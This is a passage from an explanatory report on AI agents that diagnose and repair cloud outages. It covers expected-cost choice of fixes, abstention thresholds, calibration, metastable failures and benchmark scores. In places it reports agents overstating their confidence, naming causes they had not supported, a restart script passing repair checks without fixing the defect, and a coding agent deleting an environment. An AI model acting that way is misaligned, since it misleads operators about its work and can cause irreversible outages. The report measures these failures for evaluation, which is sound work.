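Two events that happen close together may have nothing to do with each other, especially at a company that changes its software often. Suppose a company makes 40 changes a day at random times. The chance that at least one falls in the half hour before an unrelated outage is

1 − *e*^(−40/48) ≈ 57%

If a third of outages come from a change made in the previous half hour, finding a change in that window raises the probability that a change caused the outage from 33% to only 47%. At a company that makes only two changes a day, it would raise the probability to 92%. Anthropic keeps a list of major changes for Claude to search. Palcuie finds it useful for generating leads, but warns that Claude may announce a root cause when it has found only three possibilities.

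The order of events is also a limited guide to the cause. Many systems record metrics once a minute, while a lost cache can slow a database within seconds, so both problems can appear to start at the same time. Effects can also worsen their causes, as when slow replies at the shop cause retries, which make replies even slower.

The order in which components show trouble can mislead a diagnosis, even when that order is clear. Gopal and Krishnan originally told their model to favour whichever component showed trouble first. When they removed that instruction in a test on 78 failures, the number of fully correct answers rose from 11 to 19, though they ran this comparison only once. They suspect that the earliest anomalies were often left over from the previous fault, because the faults in this collection followed one another so closely.

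Better checks look for something that would be true under one explanation and false under another. In Wang and colleagues' example from the telecom system, EviRCA had to explain a failure between 04:00 and 04:30. The cards pointed to two databases, two slow programs and two busy machines. Users' requests were not affected until 04:19, so the model ruled out the databases, whose brief spikes had ended by about 04:03. One of the slow programs had been using unusually high processor time since 04:19, while another program on the same machine was healthy. A fault in the whole machine should have affected both. The databases that the slow program depended on were also normal, so the trouble had not spread from them, which left the program itself as the cause.

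The same kinds of check work at the shop. The unchanged number of customers already rules out real demand as the cause. If machines still running the old version fail just as often, the payment release is probably not to blame. If the lost cache is the cause, the extra database queries should be mostly for data the cache used to hold, as query 5 showed.

When passive checks can't identify the cause, an operator can change something and watch the result. Palcuie recommends this for suspicious releases that are easy to roll back. At the shop, if errors stayed at 12% after a rollback, that would be strong evidence that the release wasn't the cause. A fall in errors would be less conclusive, because some incidents clear up without intervention. Rolling back only half of the payment machines would be a better test, since a coincidental recovery should show up in both halves. But even a partial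 rollback takes time and can do harm.

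## Choice of fix: probability, cost and reversibility

At some point the operator has to act without being sure of the cause. A fix for a less likely cause may be worth trying first if it is quicker to try or easier to undo. *ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for judging AI advice in industrial settings, scores diagnosis and action separately because a system can name the right cause and recommend the wrong action, or contain a problem without knowing exactly what caused it. In *SREGym*, Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) found that agents each ended between 22% and 62% of the simulated failures they had misdiagnosed.

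### The expected cost of each action

One way to compare actions is by their expected cost. For each action, the operator multiplies the probability of every possible cause by the loss if that cause turns out to be the true one, then adds up the results:

expected cost(action) = Σ P(cause) × loss(action, cause)

Suppose the shop's operator knows about the payment release, the missing cache node and the doubled requests, but hasn't yet checked whether errors rose before the node disappeared. The probabilities and losses in the table are invented. A loss is the number of minutes until checkouts work again, including the time to notice that a fix has failed and try another.

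| Action | Bad deployment (0.5) | Lost cache (0.4) | Real demand (0.1) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roll back the release | 5 | 30 | 30 | 17.5 |
| Restore the cache | 35 | 10 | 35 | 25 |
| Ask a person first | 22 | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| Rebuild the whole environment | 20, or 780 in one case out of 20 | the same | the same | 58 |

For the rollback, the sum is 0.5 × 5 + 0.4 × 30 + 0.1 × 30 = 17.5. "Ask a person first" is abstention, in which the recommender proposes nothing and an engineer investigates before anyone changes the system.

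Rolling back is the best decision given what the operator knows at that moment, because it has the lowest expected cost. It will still waste half an hour, because the true cause is the lost cache.

The best first fix can also target a less likely cause. If the lost cache had a probability of 0.45 and the bad deployment 0.40, restoring the cache first would lose 23.75 minutes on average and rolling back the deployment only 20, because a mistaken rollback loses less time. With these losses, restoring the cache is the better first move only if the cache is more than 20 percentage points more likely than the deployment to be the cause.

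Rebuilding the environment would work whatever the cause, and in 19 cases out of 20 it takes less time than asking. In the remaining case it causes a disaster that lasts 13 hours, which accounts for 39 of the 58 minutes that rebuilding takes on average. An Amazon cloud outage lasted that long after the company's coding agent, Kiro, deleted an environment. Rebuilding would be faster on average than asking only if the chance of disaster were below about 1 in 380, and few companies have rebuilt an environment often enough to know whether it is.

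#### When to abstain

If the probability that the release caused the outage is *p*, a rollback takes an average of 5*p* + 30(1 − *p*), or 30 − 25*p*, minutes. This equals the 22 minutes for asking when *p* is 0.32, so asking is better below that. Restoring the cache takes longer and is worse when wrong, so it is better than asking only if the probability that the cache is at fault is above 0.52. A single cut-off for all actions would therefore lead to wrong decisions. For example, a cut-off of 0.50 would block a rollback at 0.40, which is worth trying, and allow a cache restore at 0.51, which is not.

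DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive the general rule for cases in which a correct action costs nothing. A system should act only if its chance of being right is above

1 − (cost of asking) / (cost of an error)

If an error is four times as bad as asking, the threshold for acting without asking is 75%. At the shop, this rule would give 27% for the rollback, but the threshold is 32% because even a correct rollback takes five minutes.

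#### What another check is worth

The operator can also run another query before choosing. Here, it shows that errors stayed at 0.1% for the first 13 minutes after the release, until 02:08. Suppose a bad release would produce this pattern in only one case out of five, while a cache loss or a surge in demand at 02:08 always would. The result then lowers the probability of a bad release from 50% to 17% and raises that of a lost cache from 40% to 67%. The expected outage is now 18.3 minutes if the operator restores the cache and 25.8 minutes if they roll back, so restoring the cache has become the best action.

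If errors had risen earlier, the release would certainly be the cause, and a rollback would take five minutes. Averaged over both possible results, the fix would take 13 minutes after the check and 17.5 without it. The check is therefore worth making if it takes less than four and a half minutes, and a query like this normally takes seconds.

### What the usual mitigations do, and when they do harm

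Operators have a small set of generic mitigations, and each can make some outages worse.

| Mitigation | When it helps | When it does harm |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback: return to the previous version | A recent change is at fault | The old version can't read data written by the new one, or lacks an urgent security fix |
| Restart: stop a program and start it again | The program is stuck or has run out of memory | It interrupts work that was succeeding, empties caches and makes every client reconnect at once |
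| Added capacity: start more servers | Real demand exceeds what the servers can handle | The new servers send more work to a shared component that is already overloaded |
| Failover: move traffic to a standby or another site | The fault is confined to one machine or site | The standby is too small, lacks the latest data or has the same fault |
| Load shedding: reject some requests so that the rest succeed | The system is overloaded | It turns away important requests, or clients immediately resend the rejected ones |

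The loss from a mitigation depends on how many users it affects as well as how long it takes. At the shop, 12% of checkouts are failing. Restarting the database would make every checkout fail for five minutes, causing as many failures as about 42 minutes of the present outage. A table of losses that counted only minutes would understate the loss from the restart.

Rollback restores software that used to work, which gives it a reputation for safety, but it leaves the data as it is. If a faulty payment release charged customers twice, rolling back would prevent further double charges, but the shop would still owe refunds. *UndoBench* (2026), a test of how well agents recover from their own failed actions, sorts tasks into reversible, compensatable and irreversible ones. Creating a release tag in a code repository is reversible. A change to a database's structure, like a bank transfer, is only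 compensatable, which means a further action has to offset its effects. An urgent page to an engineer is irreversible.

A small risk of damaging data can change the best decision. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the shop's previous payment software can't read the newest records, in which case rolling back would lose 200 minutes whatever caused the outage. The expected loss from the rollback then rises from 17.5 to about 36 minutes, and asking a person becomes the best choice.

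### Failures that outlast their trigger

Removing the original trigger isn't enough to end a *metastable failure*, because the failure sustains itself. Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, trace such failures to components whose attempts to recover disturb one another. The best-known example is the retry storm, in which slow replies cause retries and the retries slow replies further, as they do at the shop.

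Their model of a retry storm has a server that can handle 35 requests per time step and customers who normally send 30. Customers resend any request that isn't answered within four steps. After a small surge, the server clears the backlog with its spare capacity. But once about 140 requests are waiting, each new one waits four steps, so the customer resends it. Every request is then sent at least twice, and the server receives 60 or more per step. The backlog keeps growing even after customers return to 30 new requests per step, and the server spends much of its time on repeats of requests it has already answered.

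A metastable failure continues after its trigger has gone. In a simulation in *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025), the queue was still full 600 seconds after traffic had returned to normal. Such failures are rare, but they make up a notable share of large outages. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites a study of 22 cases at 11 organisations, in which retries were the most common reason the failure persisted. The study counted at least 4 of 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services in a decade as metastable.

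The model also shows why added capacity may not be enough. To stop the backlog growing, the server would have to handle more than 60 requests per step, instead of 35. Once the wait reaches eight steps, each request is sent three times and the server would have to handle more than 90. Delay makes this kind of outage harder to end, so a fixed estimate of 22 minutes for asking a person would be too low.

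Load shedding is the standard response because it directly reduces the system's work. Incident reports also describe more drastic measures, such as restarting the whole system or cutting off communication between its parts. Farahbakhsh and colleagues argue that shedding treats the symptom. In their example, the failure disappears if clients wait longer after each failed attempt, or if the server handles original requests before retries. A team would normally have to build either change into the software before the outage.

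Half of the shop's requests are retries. If they are enough to keep the database overloaded, replacing the cache node won't end the outage by itself, especially since the new node starts empty. The operator would also have to limit retries or turn away some customers until the database catches up.

Metastability also means that a rollback that doesn't end the outage is weaker evidence that the release was harmless, because a bad release can start a retry storm that continues after the rollback. An agent that treated this evidence as proof would rule out the actual cause.

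Agents have trouble diagnosing metastable failures. Clark and colleagues created one in a hotel booking application by setting a 50-millisecond timeout and up to 30 retries, sending 3,000 requests a second and briefly slowing the processors. In their metastable cases, agents reliably identified the trigger in the application, but none identified both interacting components. One agent found the resource limit but dismissed the application's part in the failure as a side effect.

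### Ranking fixes by their predicted effect

The losses in the shop's table are invented, and an operator's estimates during a real outage may not be much better. Software can calculate such losses for a computer network. *Mitigating the Performance Impact of Network Failures in Public Clouds* (Namyar, Arzani and colleagues, 2023) describes SWARM, a system from Microsoft and the University of Southern California that predicts how each possible mitigation would affect users' connections. The cloud provider in the study wants a mitigation in place within five minutes of locating a fault, while the physical repair may take days.

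SWARM needs a map of the network, the location and approximate severity of the fault, statistics on normal traffic, and a list of mitigations to compare. It then works in four steps:

1. It generates many plausible samples of traffic, because the provider doesn't record every connection.
2. For each mitigation, it samples the routes that this traffic might take through the altered network.
3. It estimates the speed of long transfers and the completion time of short ones. For a long transfer, it works out whether lost data or competition for capacity is the main limit.
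4. It combines the samples and ranks the mitigations by a measure that the operator chooses, such as the speed of the slowest 1% of connections.

In one example based on real incidents, a link corrupts about one packet in 100,000. The provider's written procedure is to disable such a link, and connections at the slow end (the first percentile) then run at 3.6 megabits per second. If the link stays in service, they run at about 14 megabits per second, because losing the link's capacity slows them more than the errors do. If the link corrupted one packet in 100, disabling it could be the right choice.

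Then a cable breaks elsewhere in the network. If the operator has already disabled the faulty link and does nothing more, the slow connections drop to 2.7 megabits per second. An older automatic system would also disable the congested equipment, which would bring them to 3.2. The best option is to re-enable the faulty link, which brings them back to about 14. A recommender that considered only new actions, or assumed that some action is always better than none, would miss this option.

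On common failures, SWARM chose the best mitigation or one at most 9% worse. On more complicated failures, its choice was at most 29% worse than the best. In the later version of the work, *Enhancing Network Failure Mitigation with Performance-Aware Ranking*, Namyar, Ghavidel and colleagues (2025) report improvements of orders of magnitude in speed and completion time on incidents from a large cloud provider.

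SWARM needs the fault's location, or at least probabilities for several locations, and it can rank only the mitigations on its list. It also benefits from the well-understood rules by which networks share capacity. An online shop has no comparable model of how its payment software, database and customers' apps will react to a rollback. Its operator could still copy SWARM by including "do nothing" and "undo the last fix" in every comparison.

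### Trying a fix and undoing it

When nobody can predict the effect of a fix, an agent can try one, measure the result and undo it if things get worse. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of agents built to repair cloud systems this way without human help. Separate agents detect the failure, diagnose it, attempt a repair and undo failed repairs. The detection and diagnosis agents have read-only access to the cloud system.

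Stratus measures the severity of a failure as a weighted sum of active alerts, broken service commitments and unhealthy machines. A complete crash counts as infinitely severe. Each attempted repair is a *transaction*, a group of up to 20 commands that Stratus either keeps or reverses as a whole:

1. Record the present state and its severity.
2. Run the commands.
3. Measure the severity again. If it is no higher than before, keep the changes.
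4. Otherwise, or if the system has crashed, restore the recorded state.

Under the guarantee that Chen and colleagues call transactional no-regression, severity is never higher than when Stratus first detected the failure, once each transaction has been kept or reversed. They prove this by showing that no step leaves severity higher than before. Reading data changes nothing, Stratus keeps a transaction only if it hasn't raised severity, and reversing a transaction restores the earlier state.

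The proof rests on three assumptions:

- Only one agent can change the system at a time.
- Undoing a transaction restores the earlier state exactly.
- Each transaction has a limited number of commands.

The guarantee doesn't cover what happens during a transaction. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, an attempt to install a bad software image raises severity from 15 to 24 and then 30 before Stratus restores it to 15, and users would experience the rise. The proof also assumes that only agents change the system, but a real outage can worsen by itself, and engineers or automatic scaling may make changes at the same time.

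The hardest assumption to satisfy is that a fix can be undone exactly. Stratus rejects commands it can't reverse or replaces them with safer ones, for example by moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. Its developers acknowledge that this may not catch every destructive command, that data inside applications is difficult to restore, and that effects on outside systems are difficult to reverse. At the shop, undoing a configuration change wouldn't remove the retries that had built up.

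Undo made a large difference in a test on 13 simulated failures with GPT-4o, a model that is now old.

| Version of Stratus | Failures repaired | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt only | 2 of 13 | 1.2 minutes |
| Further attempts without undo | 3 of 13 | 20.4 minutes |
| Further attempts with undo | 9 of 13 | 13.5 minutes |

Failed attempts evidently left the system in a state that later attempts could rarely repair. In a second test, Stratus repaired 9 of 18 failures, but in eight problems it relied on the simulated fault disappearing when a program restarted. A wrong setting or a broken disk would remain after a restart.

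Trial and error also takes time. Stratus made at least one further attempt on more than 80% of the problems in the first test, and five or more on over 30%. In a real outage, users would be waiting throughout, so a good first guess still matters even though undo limits the damage from a wrong one.

### What a calibrated confidence score is

Choosing the first guess requires probabilities, and a recommender can provide them only if its confidence scores are calibrated. A system is *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that 70% of the causes it gives 70% confidence are correct.

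To measure calibration, researchers sort predictions into groups by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The *expected calibration error* is the average gap, weighted by group size. Suppose a recommender makes 60 suggestions at 90% confidence, of which 75% are right, and 40 at 50% confidence, of which 40% are right. The gaps are 0.15 and 0.10, and the error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.13.

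An early attempt to calibrate diagnoses of cloud incidents came from Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *PACE-LM*. They treated the model that proposes the cause as a black box and had GPT-4 judge its answer in a separate process:

1. A search retrieves about 15 similar past incidents with their causes.
2. GPT-4 analyses several times whether these incidents are enough to judge the new one, and answers yes or no. The share of yes answers is the first score.
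3. GPT-4 then analyses the proposed cause and rates it on how true, well supported and informative it is. The average rating is the second score.
4. A program uses 2,000 incidents with known causes to find the best way of converting the two scores into a probability.

On 3,000 further incidents, the calibration error for causes proposed by GPT-4 was 0.261 when using the second score alone without conversion. Converting that score using known cases reduced the error to 0.157, and adding the score for sufficient evidence reduced it to 0.082. Without enough evidence, GPT-4 tended to rate wrong causes too high and right ones too low.

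The researchers also used GPT-4 to label the proposed causes as correct or incorrect, which weakens these results. People checked the causes with confidence above 80% and judged 86% of them clearly similar to the true cause. This agrees with the stated confidence, but people did not check the less confident predictions.

A well-calibrated score can still be useless for deciding which answers to trust. The GPT-4 model that proposed the causes was right 43.4% of the time, so a system that attached "43%" to every answer would have almost no calibration error. To be useful, the score also has to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

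### Why stated confidence can't go straight into the formula

The simplest way to get a probability is to ask the model for one, but its estimates are usually too high. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), agents attempted 100 difficult programming tasks, and a second agent running on the same model then estimated how likely each solution was to be correct.

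| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Repairing code differs from responding to an outage, but an error of this size would change the decision at the shop. With a 77% chance that the release is at fault, a rollback has an expected loss of 10.75 minutes and looks far better than asking. If the true chance is 22%, the expected loss is 24.5 minutes and asking is better.

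Telling the reviewer to look for faults helps. When Kaddour and colleagues told it to find bugs before giving an estimate, the share of failed solutions that it rated at 70% or higher fell from 72% to 45%. In one case, the ordinary reviewer gave a small change an 85% chance of working, while the bug-hunting reviewer gave it 25% because it noticed that another part of the program would ignore the change. For GPT-5.2-Codex, though, the instruction lowered confidence by about the same amount for right and wrong solutions. A simple statistical correction based on known results did better, cutting that model's calibration error to 0.01, but the corrected scores still barely separated right solutions from wrong ones (AUC 0.58, compared with 0.5 for guessing).

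*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) compares three ways of getting agents to report their confidence and finds all three too optimistic. It suggests that an agent that has committed to an action tends to justify it. The scores were still useful for ranking, so a recommender could use them to decide which suggestion to show first. To use them as probabilities, the recommender would have to correct them against past results.

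Good confidence scores don't ensure that a model abstains when it should. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026), using medical diagnosis as an example, points out that a model may report low confidence and answer anyway because its training favours responding. The paper proposes testing models on pairs of cases, one with enough information to answer and one without. For incidents, a pair could be the same ticket with and without the decisive log.

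Models also differ widely in how sure they have to be before they act. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models decisions to make, such as on loans and hotel bookings, and told them how accurate the prediction was likely to be. Two models preferred to act at an accuracy of about 54%, while others still preferred to ask a person at over 90%. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold. Telling GPT-5-mini that an error cost four times as much as asking, and giving it more time to reason, raised its share of correct decisions from 65% to 87%. Since the rule is a single comparison, a company can also have ordinary code apply it and use the model only to estimate the probability.

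The list of possible causes needs a "none of these" entry, which also covers the possibility that nothing is wrong. In *Causely* (2026), a vendor's study of its own diagnostic product, an agent had to find the root cause when there was no active fault. It blamed old connection errors on a program that had restarted 74 minutes earlier. When the vendor's tool reported no active root cause, the agent had grounds to say so.

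A company can test a recommender's confidence by recording each score and whether the suggestion was right. If 9 of 20 rollbacks suggested at 80% confidence were right, the best estimate for the next one is 45%. That would justify a rollback at the shop, where the operator should ask first if the chance is below 32%. But with only 20 cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 26% to 66%, so it may be below that threshold.

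Actions that nobody can undo need much stronger evidence. Suppose a fix takes 5 minutes if it is right and 780 if it is wrong, while asking a person takes 22. Applying the fix without asking is then faster on average only if its chance of being right is above about 98%. If a recommender gives such fixes a 99% chance but they are right only 90% of the time, applying them takes an average of 82.5 minutes. The company would need to see about 150 such fixes, all of them right, before it could be reasonably sure that the true rate was above 98%.

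## Correctness: how recommendations are tested and what they score

To find out how often a recommender is right, a company first has to decide what counts as right. Researchers use four definitions:

- The answer resembles the one that engineers recorded.
- An expert rates the answer as useful.
- The answer names the true cause and rests on sound evidence.
- The system recovers when someone applies the fix.

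An answer can meet one definition and fail another. Suppose the shop's review says that a cache node was lost, and that engineers ended the outage by replacing it and limiting retries. Suppose also that replacing the node isn't enough while the retries continue.

| Answer | Resembles the record | Expert's rating | True cause, soundly supported | System recovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A cache node vanished and the database is swamped. Replace the node." | Yes | High | Yes | No, the retries continue |
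| "Customer demand has doubled. Add a cache node and limit retries." | Partly | Low | No | Yes |
| "A cache node was lost. Replace it and limit retries," from an agent that read only the alert titles | Yes | High, unless the expert checks what the agent read | True cause, no support | Yes |
| "Lookups are bypassing the in-memory store. Bring back its missing server and stop apps from resending." | No, few shared words | High | Yes | Yes |

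The second answer would end the outage, but the shop might then buy servers for customers it doesn't have. The third is a lucky guess, so the same agent could be wrong next time.

### Judging a written diagnosis

Comparing an answer's text with the record is easy, but it would mark the fourth answer wrong. Text-overlap scores also had no consistent relation to incident owners' ratings in Ahmed and colleagues' study. Many tests of diagnosis therefore compare only labels, such as the name of the faulty service. However, Clark and colleagues found that agents often gave a correct answer that didn't match the label, because the predefined labels were ambiguous and overlapped.

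SREGym, their collection of simulated failures, uses a language model as the judge. The model compares the diagnosis with the true cause and answers nine yes-or-no questions:

- Three concern the location. They ask whether the diagnosis names the component where the fault began, separates it from components that failed as a result, and avoids blaming a healthy one.
- Three concern the fault. They ask whether the diagnosis gives the right mechanism, includes concrete details such as a wrong port number, and avoids naming an unrelated type of fault.
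- Three concern the scope. They ask whether the diagnosis leaves out uninvolved components, includes all the affected ones, and describes the symptoms correctly.

A diagnosis needs at least seven yes answers to pass, so it fails if it gets a whole group of questions wrong. At the shop, a diagnosis that named the right cache node but said it had run out of memory would get all three questions about the fault wrong and fail. An operator who believed that diagnosis might try to restart a node that no longer exists.

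Clark and colleagues compared the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a human expert on 100 diagnoses, and the two agreed on 95. Two other models agreed with the expert on 85 and 88, but with each other on 97. The researchers conclude that the checklist matters more than the choice of judge. The models may instead make the same mistakes, in which case a second model would catch few of the first one's errors.

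### Right answers without evidence

A judge that reads only the final diagnosis can't detect a lucky guess. *DataTrace* (Kwok, Lin and Luo, 2027) tests for lucky guesses in data pipelines, the programs that turn raw data into reports. In its main example, a dashboard shows daily revenue of $124 million instead of $127 million because one table supplies the previous day's exchange rates. Two agents name that table as the cause, but only one has inspected the exchange rates and the payments calculated from them. The other has read only the dashboard figure and a build log.

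The researchers inserted each fault themselves, so they knew the path from cause to symptom. They counted a correct answer as supported only if the agent had inspected at least half of the items on that path. On average across seven commercial models, a model named the right cause 48% of the time, and 18% of its correct answers lacked support. The test accepts only one path per fault, so the researchers may have counted some answers from sound investigations as unsupported. The test also doesn't measure whether an agent used what it had inspected.

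Diagnosis of service outages shows a similar gap. In the test cited by Lu and colleagues, agents sometimes named the right service without following a verified path to it. OpenRCA, on which Wang and colleagues tested EviRCA, checks only the final answer. Its 2026 successor, OpenRCA 2.0, is meant to check the causal steps too.

Checking the evidence can also improve the agents. When Kwok and colleagues trained a model with a signal that favoured answers supported by evidence, its overall accuracy rose from 29.2% to 36.7%, and the share of its correct diagnoses that were supported rose from 83.7% to 94.6%.

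### Tests on recorded incidents

OpenRCA and OpenRCA 2.0 use *frozen telemetry*, the recorded measurements of a past failure. Every agent sees the same data, which makes the test easy to repeat and the comparison fair. But an agent can't try a fix or run a check whose result nobody recorded.

Two other tests on fixed incidents show that diagnosis was hard for the models of mid-2026. One of them, ITBench-AA, has 59 tasks, each run three times, according to its announcement on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. In one task, users can't reach a shop because a network rule blocks its front end, and the agent has to name that rule. Agents lose points for naming additional causes, so they can't succeed by listing every possible cause. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, found that longer investigations didn't produce better answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged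 83 turns and scored 30%, while GPT-5.5 averaged 31 turns and scored about 46%. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 47%.

Traversal, which sells a diagnostic product, built *ORCA-Bench* with two universities. The test contains 1,079 expert-validated incidents, with 50 gigabytes of telemetry from an application of 19 services. The best models found the root cause 25% of the time, and models named an implausible cause in up to 40% of incidents. An operator would have to spend time ruling out those false causes.

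### Live tests and the restart loop

AIOpsLab and ITBench, the IBM test on which ITBench-AA is based, let an agent change a running system. The test software deploys an application, introduces a fault and checks whether the agent has repaired the fault. This definition of correctness is the closest of the four to what users care about, but only if the check is sound.

According to Clark and colleagues, a script that only restarts programs could pass 8 of 18 repair tasks in ITBench (44%) without diagnosing anything. The script works because some simulated faults disappear when a program restarts, which also helped Stratus in its second test. The restart also clears the alert, so a check based on the alert treats the task as solved even though the underlying defect remains.

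Similarly, if the operator restarted the shop's checkout service, the alert might stop for a few minutes even though the cache node was still missing, because a service that is starting up handles no requests and so reports no failures.

Some live tests also create symptoms without a defect, for example by dropping network packets. The only real remedy is to switch off the tool that drops them, and in AIOpsLab and ITBench an agent can find and disable this tool. SREGym introduces actual defects, such as a wrong port or a missing setting, and hides the software that introduces them. It then checks whether the defect is gone, users' requests succeed and the programs are healthy.

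Testers can also check a repair by trying to reproduce the original failure. In *Executable Ground Truth*, C and Yashwanth had agents edit the faulty source code, then ran a program that triggers the bug. Three models that reason before answering fixed all five incidents. Three others fixed one each, and failed on the rest mostly because they never finished. A test that graded only a written report would not have shown this.

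### What agents score on SREGym

SREGym has 90 problems on applications that run under Kubernetes, the standard software for managing programs across many machines. For each problem, an agent has 30 minutes to submit a diagnosis and then repair the system. It succeeds end to end only if the diagnosis and repair are both right in the same run.

Clark and colleagues ran each problem three times with Stratus, the agent that can undo its fixes, and with two general coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. They then repeated the test with noise, or harmless disturbances such as an unrelated program that crashes and recovers. Every five minutes, the test software added two disturbances of two minutes each.

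| Agent and model | Right diagnosis | Successful repair | Both | Both, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% | 75.6% | 60.7% | 53.7% |
| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% | 78.5% | 54.8% | 39.6% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 63.7% | 53.3% | 45.9% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 40.4% | 27.4% | 26.7% |

Noise made every agent worse at diagnosis, mainly because agents treated the first plausible anomaly as the cause. Some of these anomalies were ordinary features of the application. In one problem, the fault was an invalid database password. Agents found that a basic network connection to the database worked but the application's own connection failed, which is consistent with a wrong password. They still often attributed the fault to a low memory limit, and one agent did so even though it had mentioned the password setting several times during the run.

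The agents did much worse on unfamiliar kinds of failure. Of the 90 problems, 34 came from AIOpsLab and ITBench, 43 were new but similar, and 13 involved kinds of failure that the older tests lacked, such as faulty hardware. The table shows how often agents got both the diagnosis and the repair right.

| Agent and model | From older tests (34) | New but similar (43) | New kinds (13) | New kinds, with noise |
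|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 60.8% | 70.5% | 28.2% | 48.7% |
| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | 63.7% | 58.9% | 17.9% | 10.3% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 57.8% | 61.2% | 15.4% | 17.9% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 27.5% | 32.6% | 10.3% | 12.8% |

Claude Code's success rate on the new kinds of problems rose from 28.2% to 48.7% when the researchers added noise. Noise is unlikely to have helped that much. With 13 problems and three runs each, the rise amounts to 8 more successes out of 39, so the exact percentages in this group are unreliable. The drop from familiar to new kinds of problems is more convincing because every agent scored lower on the new ones.

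One new problem simulates a disk that sometimes fails to read data, which crashes the database on that machine with an input/output error. In nine runs without noise, no diagnosis earned more than two of the nine yes answers. The agents blamed dropped connections, too many user requests or poor error handling in the application, and none suggested that the hardware might be faulty.

Clark and colleagues warn that even a high score isn't enough to show that an agent is safe on a live service. SREGym's largest application has about 40 services, while large companies run thousands, and its noise includes only a few of the disturbances real systems produce.

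### Successful repairs after a wrong diagnosis

SREGym scores the diagnosis and the repair separately, so its results show how much a correct diagnosis helps the repair. The first two columns of figures come from the runs without noise. The last column is calculated from those two columns and the diagnosis rates.

| Agent and model | Repaired after a right diagnosis | Repaired after a wrong diagnosis | Share of all repairs that followed a wrong diagnosis |
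|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 84% | 54% | 20% |
| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | 89% | 62% | 30% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 76% | 35% | 16% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 68% | 22% | 32% |

Repairs were much more common after a correct diagnosis, perhaps partly because some problems are easier both to diagnose and to repair. Even after a correct diagnosis, up to a third of runs ended without a repair.

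Agents repaired misdiagnosed failures in two ways. Sometimes they recognised a symptom and applied a standard fix that happened to work. Other times they noticed that the failure continued, formed a new hypothesis and tried again. Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 averaged 3.8 repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.9 after a right one.

A wrong diagnosis can also misdirect every attempted fix. In one problem, a bad setting made programs spend too much time clearing unused memory. An agent saw a delay of about 300 milliseconds between two services and concluded that a network rule was slowing the traffic. It tried to remove the rule, which did not exist, and never restarted the programs. Restarting them would have cleared the backlog.

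A company can't judge a recommender's explanations by how often its fixes work. For Stratus with Sonnet 4.6, three in ten successful repairs followed a diagnosis that failed the checklist. If engineers copied those diagnoses into tickets, a retrieval system would later present them as the causes of past incidents.

### A perfect score on SREGym-Lite

Scores on SREGym-Lite, a smaller version of the test, rose quickly during 2026. On 15 October, Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, announced a version for on-call work. *Introducing Devin Oncall* (Rachleff, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that it diagnosed and repaired all 17 faults in SREGym-Lite. The table gives the best published end-to-end score for each model as of 15 October.

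| Model | Agent | Diagnosis and repair both right |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Code | 45.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 76.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | CloudThinker | 76.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Devin Oncall | 85.3% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Devin Oncall | 94.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Devin Oncall | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Devin Oncall | 100% |

CloudThinker, a competing agent, also scored 100% with GPT-6 Astra. A perfect score therefore doesn't require anything unique to Devin, and stronger models probably account for much of the rise.

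The 100% isn't directly comparable with the 60.7% that Claude Code scored on the full test in May. Lite has 17 faults instead of 90, and Cognition calls it "more curated". It is unclear how SREGym's developers chose the faults, or whether Lite includes any of the 13 problems that gave agents the most trouble. A random selection of 17 would contain two or three of them on average. Even if the selection was representative, 17 out of 17 is consistent with a true success rate as low as about 80%.

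The faults in Lite have also changed, because the SREGym team replaced the set of 21 that it had on 4 September. *Jev-Driven SRE Diagnosis* (Su, Pial and colleagues, 2026) tested the September set with a pipeline that had no language-model agent. Ordinary code collected the system's state and summarised the signs of trouble for each component. Jev, a fast and cheap model that can only choose from supplied options, then picked the likely origin of the fault and the evidence for it.

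In one fault, a program kept running out of memory. Its configuration specified a limit of 256 megabytes, but another component reduced this to 16 whenever a new copy of the program started. The code found the mismatch and the component that could have caused it. Jev only had to select the affected program, the type of cause and the best piece of evidence. The pipeline passed all five attempts at this fault.

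Overall, it passed 80 of 105 diagnoses (76.2%), with a median time of 14.6 seconds. It passed all five attempts on 16 of the 21 faults and failed every attempt on the rest. Many of these faults were evidently visible in the system's own configuration and status, so a program written to check the right places could find them. The researchers helped build SREGym, so they may have known better than most what to collect. Su and colleagues also scored only the diagnosis, whereas Devin had to repair the system too.

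Rachleff and colleagues say the perfect score shows only that models can find bugs in contained systems, whereas real investigations involve old, convoluted software and huge amounts of telemetry. In such settings, agents still stop at the first plausible cause, so Cognition added a second agent that reviews the investigation for errors such as ignoring evidence against the current explanation.

### Sixty faults in an hour

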